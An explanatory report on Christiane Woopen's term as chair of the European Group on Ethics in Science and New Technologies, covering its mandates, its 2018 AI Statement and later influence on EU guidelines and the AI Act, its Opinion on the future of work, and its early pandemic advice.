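# Christiane Woopen as chair of the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies

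## What is the European Group on Ethics, and what does its chair do?

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE) is an independent body of up to 15 experts that advises the European Commission, the executive branch of the European Union, on ethical questions in science and technology. Its members come from philosophy, law, and the natural and social sciences. They cannot make or block rules, and the Commission decides what to do with their advice. Christiane Woopen, a German medical ethicist, chaired the group from April 2017 until its mandate ended in 2021. During that time, the group wrote about artificial intelligence, digital work, the COVID-19 pandemic and genome editing. These texts are collective, so how much credit Woopen can be given for them depends partly on what the chair of such a group can do.

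### From the biotechnology advisers to the group of 2017

The European Commission set up the group's predecessor, the Group of Advisers on the Ethical Implications of Biotechnology, on 20 November 1991 (*Commission Decision (EU) 2016/827*, 2016). On 16 December 1997 it replaced the advisers with the EGE, whose remit covers all areas of science and technology. The EGE has worked under a series of mandates, which are Commission decisions that set its task, membership and working rules. Markus Frischhut, a professor of EU law in Innsbruck who compared the two latest mandates in 2021, counts the May 2016 mandate as the fifth. By then the group had grown from six members to 15.

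The fifth mandate had a difficult start. Since 2000 the EGE had belonged to the Bureau of European Policy Advisers, which reported directly to the Commission President. Jean-Claude Juncker, the new President, abolished the bureau in November 2014. According to Science|Business' *Work of EU science ethics advisory group to continue next year* (2015), the unit that replaced it provided no money for travel, and EGE members missed several meetings. Their past reports disappeared from the Commission's website for a time, and they tried unsuccessfully to arrange a meeting with Juncker. In October 2015 the Commission announced that the group would continue in the research department, under the research commissioner, Carlos Moedas, and said it hoped to have the group running again in the first half of 2016.

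The Commission adopted the group's new mandate in Decision 2016/827 of 20 May 2016, then replaced it within a week with Decision 2016/835 of 25 May. The articles that Frischhut quotes from the second decision match the first. A public call for members then drew over 200 candidates, according to the VPH Institute's *Commission appoints new advisory group on ethics in science and new technologies*. Juncker and Moedas appointed 15 of them on 30 March 2017, ten months into the five-year mandate, which left the new group a little over four years.

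### How Woopen became chair

Woopen took her medical degree in Bonn and worked in gynaecology and obstetrics before she turned to bioethics. By 2017 she was professor of ethics and theory of medicine at the University of Cologne, where she had founded a centre for research and public outreach on health questions. She had also done a similar job before. As the German Ethics Council (2012) announced, its members elected her chair of that 26-member national body in April 2012, and she held the post until 2016. (The German government's Data Ethics Commission, which she co-chaired from 2018 to 2019, is a separate national body.)

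Amanda Stringfellow interviewed Woopen for the magazine *Research Europe* in 2017, after what Stringfellow called "months of uncertainty" for the group. Woopen said the members wanted to make a strong contribution on pressing questions and to promote "the interests of the European people" in a debate based on values. The second aim is wider than the group's formal task. Its members must act in the public interest, but they advise the Commission and have no mandate to represent the public.

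Under Article 5 of the mandate, the members elect a chairperson and a deputy from among themselves by simple majority. Two short biographies, Academia Europaea's *Christiane Woopen* and one from the Council of Europe, both say that in April 2017 Woopen "has been appointed as chair", which makes it sound as if the Commission chose her. The European Commission's notice, *President Juncker and Commissioner Moedas Appoint New EGE to advise Commission* (2017), announces 15 members and no chair. The members were due to hold their first meeting on 24 and 25 April 2017, which fits the month in the biographies.

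Past practice also suggests an election. The European Commission (2001) reported that the members of an earlier EGE elected Noëlle Lenoir as president at their first meeting in May 2001. In 2015 Julian Kinderlerer, then head of the group, told Science|Business that he expected elections to continue. So it is almost certain that the Commission President appointed Woopen as a member and that her fellow members then elected her chair, most likely at the April meeting. This conclusion is based on the rule, the date and past practice rather than on minutes of the vote. The only contrary evidence is the word "appointed" in two biographies, which are so alike that they probably come from the same text.

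Some of the members who elected Woopen had led ethics bodies themselves. The member list published by RI-LINKS2UA, a project on research links with Ukraine, includes Kinderlerer, the group's former president, and Jonathan Montgomery, who chaired the Nuffield Council on Bioethics in Britain from 2012 to 2017.

### The working rules of the 2016 mandate

The Commission could ask the group for advice on a subject, and when doing so could point it to issues that the European Parliament or the Council, where the member states' governments sit, considered important. The group could also propose a subject itself, in which case the chair made the request and the Commission's services had to agree. The Commission also had to agree to the group's work programme, including any analysis the group did on its own initiative. Each request had to set out the parameters of the analysis, and when the Commission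 made the request, it also set a deadline.

The advice then took one of two main forms. An Opinion is the full, numbered form, which must review the state of the science, analyse the ethical issues thoroughly and make recommendations. A Statement is a shorter text for cases where the Commission needs advice sooner than an Opinion would allow, and the group can follow it with an Opinion if necessary. The group's 2018 text on artificial intelligence is a Statement, so it did not have to include the scientific overview that an Opinion requires.

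The members' discussions were confidential while they worked on a text, unless a simple majority voted to open them to the public and the Commission's representative agreed. The representative also decided whether to invite outside experts, start studies or allow working groups. Agendas, minutes and Opinions were supposed to be public, with exceptions for protected interests.

The members had to seek consensus. If they did not adopt an Opinion unanimously, it had to include the dissenting view as a "minority opinion", with the names of those who held it. The finished Opinion went to the Commission President and, after publication, to the Parliament and the Council. The Commission also had to hold a public round table on each Opinion. The mandate required only that Statements be published on the group's website, and its rule on minority opinions did not mention them.

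The work was part-time and unpaid, though the Commission covered travel and subsistence. The mandate provided for at least six meetings a year, involving around 12 working days. At that rate Woopen's group would have had about 50 working days over its existence, though members presumably also read and drafted at home. Under the European Commission's *Decisión (UE) 2024/1997 de la Comisión* (2024), members now receive 450 euros for a full day and may work up to 40 days a year, or up to 60 for the chair and vice-chairs.

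### What a chair could and could not decide

The chair's formal powers were small. She put the group's own proposals to the Commission, and the research department had to organise the group's work "in close cooperation" with her. She could not choose the members, fix the calendar or start an inquiry without the Commission's agreement. She also could not adopt a text alone or suppress a dissent from an Opinion. The group had 15 members, including her, and the mandate gave her no casting vote.

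In practice, the chair also speaks for the group. The programme of the German Ethics Council's *26th Forum of National Ethics Councils (NEC)* (2020) lists Woopen as presenting the EGE's joint advice on the pandemic on 18 November 2020. A chair may also have considerable informal influence through leading the discussion and helping to plan the work, but it is hard to know how much Woopen had because the discussions were confidential.

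The rapporteur's role is separate from the chair's. A rapporteur leads the drafting of a particular text, which the whole group then discusses and adopts. The role comes from the group's working practice, and neither the 2016 mandate nor its successor mentions it. The chair may be the rapporteur, but often another member is. A sentence in an Opinion or a Statement is therefore the EGE's position, and it would be a mistake to quote it as Woopen's own view merely because she was chair.

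Article 5(12) required the group to produce a report on its activities before the end of its mandate, under the chair's responsibility. Such a report would have come closer to the chair's own account. CORDIS's *European Group on Ethics report assesses past work* describes an earlier one, for 2001 to 2005, which reviewed the group's work and included reflections by individual members. It is unclear whether Woopen's group published one. The register entry in EU Monitor's *European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (High Level) (EGE)* refers readers to the group's website for its Opinions, Statements, event proceedings and "activity reports (1991-2021)". But those dates may describe the collection as a whole, and no separate report for 2017 to 2021 seems to be in circulation.

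### The mandate of 2021

The Commission adopted the next mandate on 9 February 2021, and most of it applied from 28 May, the day the old one ended. Frischhut finds that the two do not differ substantially. The main novelty, in his view, is that the European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2021/156* (2021) sets up the EGE for an indefinite period instead of five years, although a later Commission President could reverse this. Members now serve terms of up to three years instead of two and a half, and the criteria for choosing them appear in the call for applications instead of the decision. The chair no longer has to produce an activity report but is now responsible for the minutes. Members who vote against a text or abstain may now attach their reasons to Statements as well as to Opinions.

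Frischhut also raises two worries about the group's independence. The first is about its place in the Commission. He writes that moving the EGE from the President's policy bureau to the research department made sense for its subject matter, but that one could also call it a "downgrading". The events of 2014 and 2015 give this some support, because the group lost its direct line to the President. However, it had already been short of money and attention while it still formally had that line, and Juncker assured the members that he would continue to listen to them. Frischhut regards the new mandate as more flexible because it refers to the "responsible Commission department", but this flexibility may be slight, since Article 4 of the same decision still places that department in the Directorate-General for Research and Innovation.

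Frischhut also worries about the group's freedom to choose its subjects. The responsible department has to agree to any analysis the EGE proposes on its own initiative, which he remarks "might sound like a veto right", though he adds that it may not have been a big issue so far. He is discussing the 2021 text, but the 2016 mandate had nearly the same clause, with "the Commission" in place of the department, so Woopen worked under the same possible veto. Such a veto can limit the group even if it is never used, if members avoid proposing what they expect the Commission to refuse.

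### What the group adopted, and when Woopen's term ended

Seven texts are known from this period. The list takes its numbering from Frischhut and its dates from TU Delft's *New EGE statement on ethics and governance for responsible future making*, EU Reporter's *New members of the European Group on Ethics in Science* (2022) and the Research Council of Lithuania's *Ethics advisors publish statement on values for the future*.

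- 2018: Statement on artificial intelligence and "autonomous" systems
- 2018: Opinion 30, on the future of work
- April 2020: first recommendations on the COVID-19 pandemic
- 2020: a further text on COVID-19 and health crises
- 2020: Opinion 31, on pandemic preparedness and management, written jointly with the Commission's chief scientific advisers and its President's special adviser on COVID-19
- 19 March 2021: Opinion 32, on the ethics of genome editing
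- 9 June 2021 (publication): Statement on values and the role of ethics in governance

The last of these came out 12 days after the mandate expired, which makes it less clear when Woopen stopped being chair. The formal date is most likely 28 May 2021, when the repeal of the old mandate took effect. A biography on a German research ministry website, BMBF's *Professor Dr. Christiane Woopen, Ethics (DE)*, also lists her as chair from 2017 to 2021. The June publication does not prove that the group was still sitting, because members can finish a text some time before it appears.

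There is a case for a later date. Members served terms of two and a half years, so two terms counted from March 2017 would have lasted into 2022. The members elected a chair for the duration of their term, so they should have voted again around autumn 2019. The 2021 decision keeps members in office until they are replaced or their term ends, which could have kept the old group on as a caretaker, though the provision seems to be meant for members appointed under the new rules. *Professor Christiane Woopen*, a Hightech-Forum profile from September 2021 or later, describes her as the current chair, but it is weak evidence because it also describes her as current co-spokesperson of the Data Ethics Commission, a post she had left in 2019.

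2021 is probably the better date for the end of Woopen's term as chair, although she had no successor for almost a year. The Commission appointed 15 new members in January 2022, who first met on 23 February. They elected Barbara Prainsack as chair in April, according to the University of Vienna's *Barbara Prainsack is the new Chair Elect of the European Group*.

In 2026 the EGE is part of a larger Ethics Advice Mechanism. A secretariat coordinates the work, and a project called SAEGE gathers evidence for the group but makes no policy recommendations of its own. According to the University of Vienna's *Barbara Prainsack, Chair of the European Group on Ethics in Science*, Prainsack was still chair in February 2025, when the Commission President extended her membership for another three years.

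## What did the group say about artificial intelligence in 2018, and was it used?

The group's first known text under Woopen is the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies' *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018), dated 9 March 2018. All 15 members adopted it, but Jeroen van den Hoven, a professor of ethics and technology at Delft, drafted it. TU Delft's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes him as the "sole rapporteur". He also argued for the text in public. Roberts (2018), in *Digital age 'desperately' needs ethical and legal guidelines*, reports that at a science conference in Toulouse that July he called for a system of institutions for AI like those that already oversee food, aviation and traffic. There is no public record of Woopen shaping the Statement beyond chairing the discussions and joining in its adoption.

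The Statement describes the technology of early 2018. Its examples include AlphaZero, a program that had recently taught itself chess in four hours, and voice assistants such as Siri, Alexa and Cortana. The group wrote that fully driverless cars were not yet on the market, whereas driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities. It also thought it impossible to understand how AlphaGo, a related program, had beaten the human champion at Go. That was fair at the time, but researchers have since found recognisable human chess concepts inside AlphaZero, so "impossible" was too strong. The central argument does not depend on these details, because the group meant it to hold for machines "however advanced and sophisticated".

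### The argument about autonomy

The group put quotation marks around "autonomous" throughout. Its reason for doing so is also the start of its argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Autonomy, in its original philosophical sense, is the capacity to set norms, rules and laws for oneself and to choose one's own goals.
2. This capacity typically involves self-awareness and acting on one's own reasons and values. Only human beings have it.
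3. Machines therefore cannot have human dignity or "the moral standing of the human person".
4. Moral responsibility is part of what it is to be a person, so people cannot shift it to machines.
5. Human dignity requires that people can intervene meaningfully in matters that concern human beings and their environment. It is therefore wrong to manage people in the way one manages objects or data, even where the technology allows it.

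The definition of autonomy is the least controversial step. Engineers use the word for a high degree of automation, and the group accepted that this usage had become common. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) uses etymology to support the distinction between autonomy and automation. "Autonomy" contains the Greek word for law, while "automaton" has to do with movement. On this view, an autonomous being prescribes its own rules, while an automaton follows a program someone else gave it.

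The claim that only humans can be autonomous is harder to defend. The group lists the mental features that go with autonomy and concludes that "therefore" only humans have it. This conclusion needs a further premise, that no machine could ever have those features, which the group does not argue for. Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, starts from much the same ethical tradition and reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that a machine could be autonomous in a sense with deep roots in ethics, that such a machine would necessarily be ethical, and that a theory covering both humans and machines can tell us when to hold each responsible. The group could reply that Hooker describes a possible machine, not an existing one. This is a good reply about the systems of 2018, but it would mean dropping the words "however advanced" from the group's claim. Even *Criticizing Ethics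 According to Artificial Intelligence*, which shares the group's dislike of the vocabulary, leaves open whether software could one day be autonomous in the sense of being responsible.

A second difficulty is that a being can have moral standing, meaning that its interests count for their own sake, without being autonomous. Newborn babies and people with advanced dementia do not legislate for themselves, yet nobody on the EGE would have denied them human dignity. Animals are not autonomous in this sense either, and Jeremy Bentham argued in 1789 that what matters in their case is whether they can suffer. The group did not quite claim that moral standing requires autonomy, since it denied machines only the standing of a human person. A machine that could suffer might still have something like the standing of an animal, but the Statement does not mention this possibility.

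The case of the babies is more awkward because it shows that the group used two ideas of dignity. In the argument above, the group links dignity to autonomy. In its later list of principles, it defines dignity as an "inherent human state of being worthy of respect", which includes babies. But by that definition, machines lack human dignity simply because they are not human, so the argument about autonomy is unnecessary.

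There is another way to defend the group's conclusion. *Robot Rights?* (2020), by Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk, treats robots as artefacts through which people act on one another, and argues that the debate should turn to the people whom such machines harm. An essay in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) similarly stresses that people create technology and must answer for how AI behaves. Human responsibility is probably a better basis for the group's policy than the claim about autonomy, because it depends on who makes and uses the machines we have, though it does not settle what we would owe to a machine with experiences of its own.

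### Responsibility and meaningful human control

The group defined moral responsibility broadly, to include causing something, having to account for it, having to pay for the damage, deserving praise or blame, and the duties of a social role. It wrote that responsibility "in whatever sense" cannot pass to a machine. That claim is too broad, because a machine can cause an accident, and the law already makes companies, which are not human beings either, pay damages. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a legal status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots. The Statement cites the parliamentary report behind that request, but only for its call for an ethical framework. The group's position is much more plausible as a claim about blame, at least for existing systems.

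The reasoning also has a gap, because it does not follow from a machine's inability to be responsible that some human is. The group itself noted that a learning system may do something neither its designer nor its user foresaw. Its answer was meaningful human control, the principle that humans and not computers should ultimately remain in control, and so be morally responsible. Under this principle, people should arrange matters so that somebody can answer for the outcome. The group credited the idea to Article 36, a campaign organisation that had proposed it for weapons.

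The group acknowledged that what makes control "meaningful" was still an open question. Van den Hoven and Filippo Santoni de Sio had just proposed two conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018): the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans who design and deploy it, and its behaviour must be traceable to at least one person who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. A system operated by a person pressing a button could still fail both conditions. The Statement includes neither, and it would have been more useful with them.

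The principle is demanding, given how the group described the technology. Maaike Harbers, a researcher in Rotterdam whom Roberts quotes on military drones, said that people can control such machines only "if we understand what is going on". The group believed that the actions of learning systems were often no longer intelligible. Together, these claims suggest that nobody should use the most opaque systems for serious decisions about people, but the group did not say so.

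The demand for human intervention is nevertheless the strongest part of the argument, because it rests on what people are owed when somebody decides about their lives. A person could reasonably want a human to hear their case even if the machine were autonomous. The main objection is that some systems detect tumours that doctors cannot see, so a doctor who overrules one may make the diagnosis worse. But the group asked only that intervention be possible, which would still allow people to follow the machine most of the time.

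### Trolley problems and "ethics shopping"

The group thought that public debate about driverless cars had become too focused on trolley problems, in which every available choice leads to someone's death. An example is whether a car that is about to hit several people should swerve and kill one person instead. Such cases encourage people to count lives and to treat the accident as given. The group wanted people to ask which earlier design decisions had led to the predicament, which values should inform the design, and who should weigh those values when they conflict.

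An accident in Arizona illustrated the point nine days later, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The crash involved no dilemma. US investigators found that the car's software did not account for people crossing away from a marked crossing, and that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the computer was driving. The safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors brought no charges against the company. This case comes close to what the group had described when it asked whether humans would become moral "crumple zones", inserted into a system just to absorb the liability.

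Trolley cases still have some use. The group also asked what status findings about people's choices in them should have. Roberts reports that, according to Ebru Burcu Dogan of the Vedecom Institute in France, people approve of a car that would kill its driver to save five pedestrians but would not want to buy one. That is useful for a regulator to know, but it does not show which car is right, and the group was correct to treat what people prefer and what is right as separate questions.

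The group used "ethics shopping" to mean that companies may move the development or use of AI to regions with lower ethical standards if each region makes its own rules. (Others later used the phrase to mean choosing whichever ethical code suits what one already does.) The risk of relocation is the group's main reason for wanting an internationally recognised framework and not just a European one. The group offered no evidence that companies were relocating in this way, so this is best read as a warning. It also urged the EU to lead, which is in tension with this concern because a region that sets strict rules before others do gives companies a reason to leave.

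### The nine principles

The group derived its principles from the EU treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights, the EU's own catalogue of rights. They vary a good deal in how much they ask:

- Human dignity: there must be limits on how algorithms classify people, especially people who do not know about it. There must also be limits, including legal ones, on leading people to believe that they are dealing with a human being when they are dealing with a machine.
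- Autonomy: people must be able to choose whether, when and how to delegate decisions to a machine. Systems must be transparent and predictable enough for users to intervene or shut them down.
- Responsibility: developers should build only systems that serve the social and environmental good, as democratic deliberation defines it, and should take a precautionary approach to risk.
- Justice, equity and solidarity: developers should prevent or find, report and neutralise discriminatory biases in data as early as possible. Societies need new ways to share the benefits of automation.
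- Democracy: public debate should decide how to regulate AI, and people should have a right to education or information about it.
- Rule of law and accountability: governments should clarify who is liable for damage, and victims need access to redress.
- Security, safety, bodily and mental integrity: developers must test systems strictly before release, for physical safety, for resistance to hacking and for their emotional effects on users.
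- Data protection and privacy: AI must not collect or spread data, or run on data, without informed consent.
- Sustainability: policy on AI must give priority to protecting the environment.

The demand for consent is stricter than EU data protection law, which allows several other grounds for using personal data, such as a contract or a legitimate interest. The group's wording is also not restricted to personal data. Taken literally, it would rule out most of the web text that companies now use to train language models. The principle of responsibility is just as ambitious, but it is unclear which democratic body would decide whether a given product serves the social good.

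Under privacy, the group added that "consideration may be given" to two new rights, but it endorsed neither. One is a right to meaningful human contact, which might matter when a robot replaces an old person's carers. The other is a right not to be profiled, measured, analysed, coached or nudged. The Rathenau Institute, a Dutch research body, had proposed similar rights to the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly in 2017. The group may have been cautious because the second right would affect much of ordinary online business, since advertising and recommendation systems work by profiling.

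### What the Commission and its expert group did with the Statement

On the day the Statement was published, the Commission announced a new expert group that would draft guidelines on AI ethics "building on" it. In the same press release, which appears as WiredGov's *Artificial intelligence*, Moedas, the research commissioner, said the text laid the groundwork for the Commission's answer. The Commission repeated this commitment in June, according to WiredGov's *AI*. The European Commission's *Future of work* (2018), a news article of 19 December about the EGE's next Opinion, described the Statement as "a cornerstone" of the Commission's AI strategy. This is good evidence that the Commission wanted people to connect its strategy with the EGE, but weaker evidence that the EGE influenced the strategy, because the article was publicity for the group from the department that hosted it.

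The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence drafted the ethics guidelines. Its 52 members came from universities, civil society and companies including Google and BMW. Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group's work, explains that the Commission also asked it for investment recommendations (Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*). The partly redacted minutes in the European Commission's *Meeting on the draft ethics guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2019) record that a representative of the EU's Catholic bishops asked what role the EGE had. The reply seems to have been that the EGE's work was among the starting points, and that one of its members attended the expert group's meetings.

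On 5 February 2019, seven weeks after the "cornerstone" article, the Commission published a letter from Woopen to President Juncker criticising the early work on AI ethics done for the Commission. Research Professional News' *Ethicist raises serious concerns about Commission approach to AI* (2019) quotes her as writing that the EGE had "serious concerns" about the work's approach, vision of society and ethical reasoning. She warned of an approach that "appears to assume technological mastery to be an end in itself" and respects values only as long as they do not hinder progress.

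Her target was very likely the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published on 18 December. The word "mastery" suggests this. EPIC's *European Commission Seeks Input on AI Policy* quotes the experts' warning in the draft that "a lack of technological mastery can cause unintentional harm". Mastery is a means of avoiding harm in that sentence, so the quotation alone does not support her charge, although she was complaining about the reasoning as a whole. In any case, the letter is hard to reconcile with the idea that the Statement had guided the early drafting as the EGE intended.

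It is also the clearest record of Woopen's own words on AI as chair, though she was writing on behalf of the group. Interviews in German or English in which she discusses AI as chair are hard to find. She was due to take part in an international privacy conference in Brussels in October 2018, and her conference biography lists her for one session. Privacy Conference 2018's *Creative Café* describes it as a workshop on "How to move towards Digital Ethics", which ran alongside the main programme with invited experts and 25 audience members. There is no known record of what she said there.

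The expert group published its final *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019, crediting the EGE with nine basic principles and stating that it built further on this work. The group used four principles rather than the EGE's nine: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. It had adapted these from AI4People, a project under the philosopher Luciano Floridi. AI4People had condensed the EGE's principles together with those of several other bodies, so the EGE was one source among many, and partly an indirect one.

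The final text was also softer in places. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that industry representatives had the principles that were meant to be non-negotiable removed. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group, said he was not proud of the compromise, though he still called it the best in the world. In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he objected to the text's title because only humans can be trustworthy, so "trustworthy AI" is "conceptual nonsense". His objection closely resembles the EGE's objection to the word "autonomous". The EGE had failed to persuade the experts to be careful about describing machines in human terms.

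### Three demands and the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024. It applies only in part so far and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. Three of the law's rules resemble demands in the Statement.

The closest match is the rule on disclosure, which requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. It has applied since 2 August 2026 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, confirms in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that this year's postponement of other duties does not affect the disclosure rule.

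The Act's ban on social scoring is narrower than the group's objection. The EGE objected to the ranking itself, comparing scoring systems to castes because they turn differences in people's properties into "different kinds of people". Since February 2025, the Act has banned scores based on social behaviour or personal characteristics, but only if they lead to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or in an unrelated context. A bank, for example, may still score its customers for credit.

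The group and the Act differ most on human oversight. The group wanted meaningful human intervention to be possible in all matters that concern human beings. The Act requires it only for "high-risk" systems, such as those for recruitment or border control, whose overseers must be able to override or stop them. These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) records that on 16 June members voted by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. Systems built into regulated products have until August 2028. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* states that the amendment entered into force on 27 July.

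Citations link the Statement to these rules, since the expert group cites the EGE and the recitals of the Act cite the expert group's guidelines. But these citations concern general principles, and none shows that a particular article exists because of the EGE. The demands were not unique to the group either. EU data protection law had restricted fully automated decisions about people since the 1990s, and the computer scientist Toby Walsh had proposed in 2016 that the law should stop machines from passing as human. The evidence therefore shows at most that the EGE added its support to existing ideas about disclosure and oversight, and that what it said about social scoring resembles the later rule.

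## What did the group say about digital work, the pandemic and genome editing?

The group published its first Opinion under Woopen, Opinion 30, on 19 December 2018, nine months after its Statement on AI. The Commission had asked the group to examine the future of work. The Opinion covers the effect of AI on jobs, the gig economy (in which people do short tasks through an app) and the software that employers use to recruit and track workers. Much of its advice is about welfare and tax rather than technology, so it is probably the most political text the group wrote in these years.

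### Why the group blamed policy as well as technology

The group accepted that digital technologies create value and make companies more efficient, but found that a small part of society was accumulating much of the wealth while others faced more hardship. It also warned that new forms of work bring insecurity as well as flexibility. According to the European Commission's summary, the group pointed to the policies and institutions that shape working conditions, saying that technologies alone are not the root cause of these problems.

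In food delivery, for example, the same app can send orders to an employee who has sick pay or to a self-employed courier who has none, and law and contract determine the difference. In 2021 Spain passed a law that presumes couriers for such apps are employees. Glovo, one of the largest delivery companies there, kept using self-employed couriers for years and announced only in December 2024 that it would switch to employing them. A law may therefore achieve little without enforcement, which also depends on institutions.

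Hardly anybody disputes the group's claim that technology alone does not cause insecure work. It is harder to show that policy matters more than technology. Apps let companies cheaply divide a job into single deliveries and supervise thousands of couriers without managers, and labour laws written for older kinds of work may not cover these jobs. Technology probably explains why insecure work grew when it did, while policy explains much of the difference between countries.

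The group distinguished three narratives about how to respond. The first aims at full employment, the second at protecting more kinds of workers, and the third at deeper change in institutions. They lead to different responses when, for example, a self-employed courier breaks a wrist and cannot ride for two months. Under the first, the courier needs a better job, perhaps after retraining. Under the second, the law should give couriers the sick pay that employees already have. Under the third, sick pay should not depend on what kind of contract people have, or whether they have one.

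### Societal upskilling and who would pay for it

"Upskilling" usually means that workers learn new skills to keep up with technology. The group thought this put too much responsibility on individuals. It called instead for "societal upskilling", which means reforming economic, political and social institutions so that everyone can live decently. The abstract of the European Commission's *Future of Work, Future of Society* (2018) describes this as "a bold re-thinking of the existing social contract", which is closest to the third narrative.

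The group recommended that the Commission and the member states consider how people could receive social security outside formal employment. It also asked the member states for fiscal policies that both encourage growth and reduce income inequality, so that people share fairly in the wealth that automation creates.

There are good reasons not to rely on retraining. Workers cannot know which skills employers will want in ten years. In 2018 many people recommended programming as a safe choice, and AI now does much of it. Retraining also does not help a courier with a broken wrist.

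But many European countries finance much of their social insurance from contributions on wages. If benefits no longer depend on a job, governments must raise more from other taxes, and some people may have less reason to work. The group seems to think governments can cover the cost by sharing out the gains from automation. This would work only if the gains are large enough and governments can tax them, which is difficult when companies can move their profits abroad.

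In the Opinion, the group gives a better answer to the worry about incentives: much essential work, such as care, is "unpaid and often invisible", a passage it quoted again in *European Solidarity and the Protection of Fundamental Rights in the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020). Someone who looks after a parent full-time is already working, so a benefit for them hardly rewards idleness. However, this supports credits for carers, which several pension systems already have, more than it supports benefits for everyone. In an experiment in 2017 and 2018, the Finnish government paid 2,000 unemployed people 560 euros a month whether or not they found work, and they worked slightly more than the comparison group. This is mildly reassuring about incentives, but we learn little from it about cost, because Finland did not have to raise taxes to extend the payment to everyone.

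The political difficulty is at least as serious. National governments decide the basic principles of their social security systems, and EU tax measures generally need unanimity, so the group addressed its largest demands partly to governments that had not asked for its advice. Moedas called the Opinion "a call to action", while Marianne Thyssen, the employment commissioner, said it would "feed into thinking on the future of work". In 2019 the member states agreed on a non-binding recommendation to extend social protection to more self-employed people, but the Commission had proposed it in March 2018, before the group issued its Opinion.

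### Software that scores job applicants

In Opinion 30, the group wanted workers to control their personal data from recruitment onwards, with rights to reply to what the data seem to show, to take the data with them (portability) and to appeal. It also wanted the principles of transparency, necessity, minimisation and proportionality to limit selection by algorithm.

Suppose that a logistics company has 40 jobs for warehouse planners and receives 2,000 applications. It buys software that gives each applicant a score out of 100, using the CV, a video interview, the applicant's postcode and public social media posts. The company rejects everybody who scores below 60. The four tests would apply roughly as follows:

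- Transparency: the company must tell applicants that software will score them, which data it uses and what happens below 60. A rejected applicant also needs to know the main reasons for the score, or the right to reply is worth little.
- Necessity: a recruiter who spent five minutes on each application would need about 167 hours, or a little over four working weeks. The software is convenient, but the company could manage without it. It fails a strict test of necessity and passes a looser one, provided that the scores actually predict who does the job well.
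- Minimisation: the company may use qualifications and relevant experience. It should drop the postcode and the social media posts, and it would need a good reason to analyse applicants' faces or voices.
- Proportionality: the benefit to the company must justify the effect on applicants. A woman who scores 58 because she spent three years raising children loses her chance of the job so that a recruiter can save five minutes. Using the score only to decide which applications to read first would be much easier to defend.

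The tests would improve this system considerably, but minimisation can conflict with fairness. If the company collects no data on applicants' sex, it will find it harder to discover that its software gives women lower scores. The AI Act therefore allows developers to use some sensitive data to detect bias, under strict conditions.

EU law now comes closest to meeting the group's demands on platform work. The EU adopted a directive on platform work in October 2024, and the member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. It limits what data platforms may process from the start of recruitment, and forbids them to process data on a worker's emotional state or private conversations. Workers can take their ratings to another platform. They can ask for an explanation of an automated decision and request a review, to which the platform must reply within two weeks. Only a human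 may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. The directive requires states to presume that people are employees if the facts show that the platform controls their work. This presumption fits the second of the group's three narratives.

The applicants in the example are not platform workers, so they have to rely on more general laws. Data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Where it allows them, it usually gives people the right to reach a human, give their view and contest the outcome. The EU's Court of Justice strengthened this protection in 2023 by ruling that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, the logistics company could not escape the rule by having a recruiter click "reject" for everyone below 60. If the video software infers emotions, it has been banned under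 the AI Act since February 2025, except for medical and safety uses. Equality law may also help the woman who scored 58.

The applicants in the example cannot yet rely on the duty to tell them about such software, because it is among the AI Act's postponed rules for high-risk systems. Their right to portability covers the data they supplied but not the score. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose rules on management by algorithm that would cover all workers.

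Much of this law can be explained without the Opinion. The EU's data protection regulation, which had applied for seven months when the Opinion appeared, already included data minimisation, data portability and the right to contest automated decisions. The group's contribution was to apply these ideas to working life as a whole, starting with recruitment.

### Suspending rights in the pandemic

The group started work on its first pandemic text, a Statement, on 26 March 2020 and issued it on 2 April. Much of it is about solidarity. The group noted that many of those who had lost their jobs because of the restrictions were poorly paid, and asked countries with enough healthcare resources to share them with those that lacked them. It also recommended giving health "a much higher priority" than economic interests, but warned that recession and the restrictions could lead to more domestic violence,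 child abuse and suicide. The ranking is therefore less clear than it looks, since protecting the economy sometimes protects health too.

The group accepted that governments may suspend some rights to save lives. It asked them to show that each measure was necessary, proportionate and supported by evidence, and to consider whether it would fall harder on some people, such as the elderly, single parents and at-risk children. It said suspensions had to be temporary, with clear criteria for ending them, such as a sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. The group wrote that the greatest danger was a "new normal" of eroded rights and liberties.

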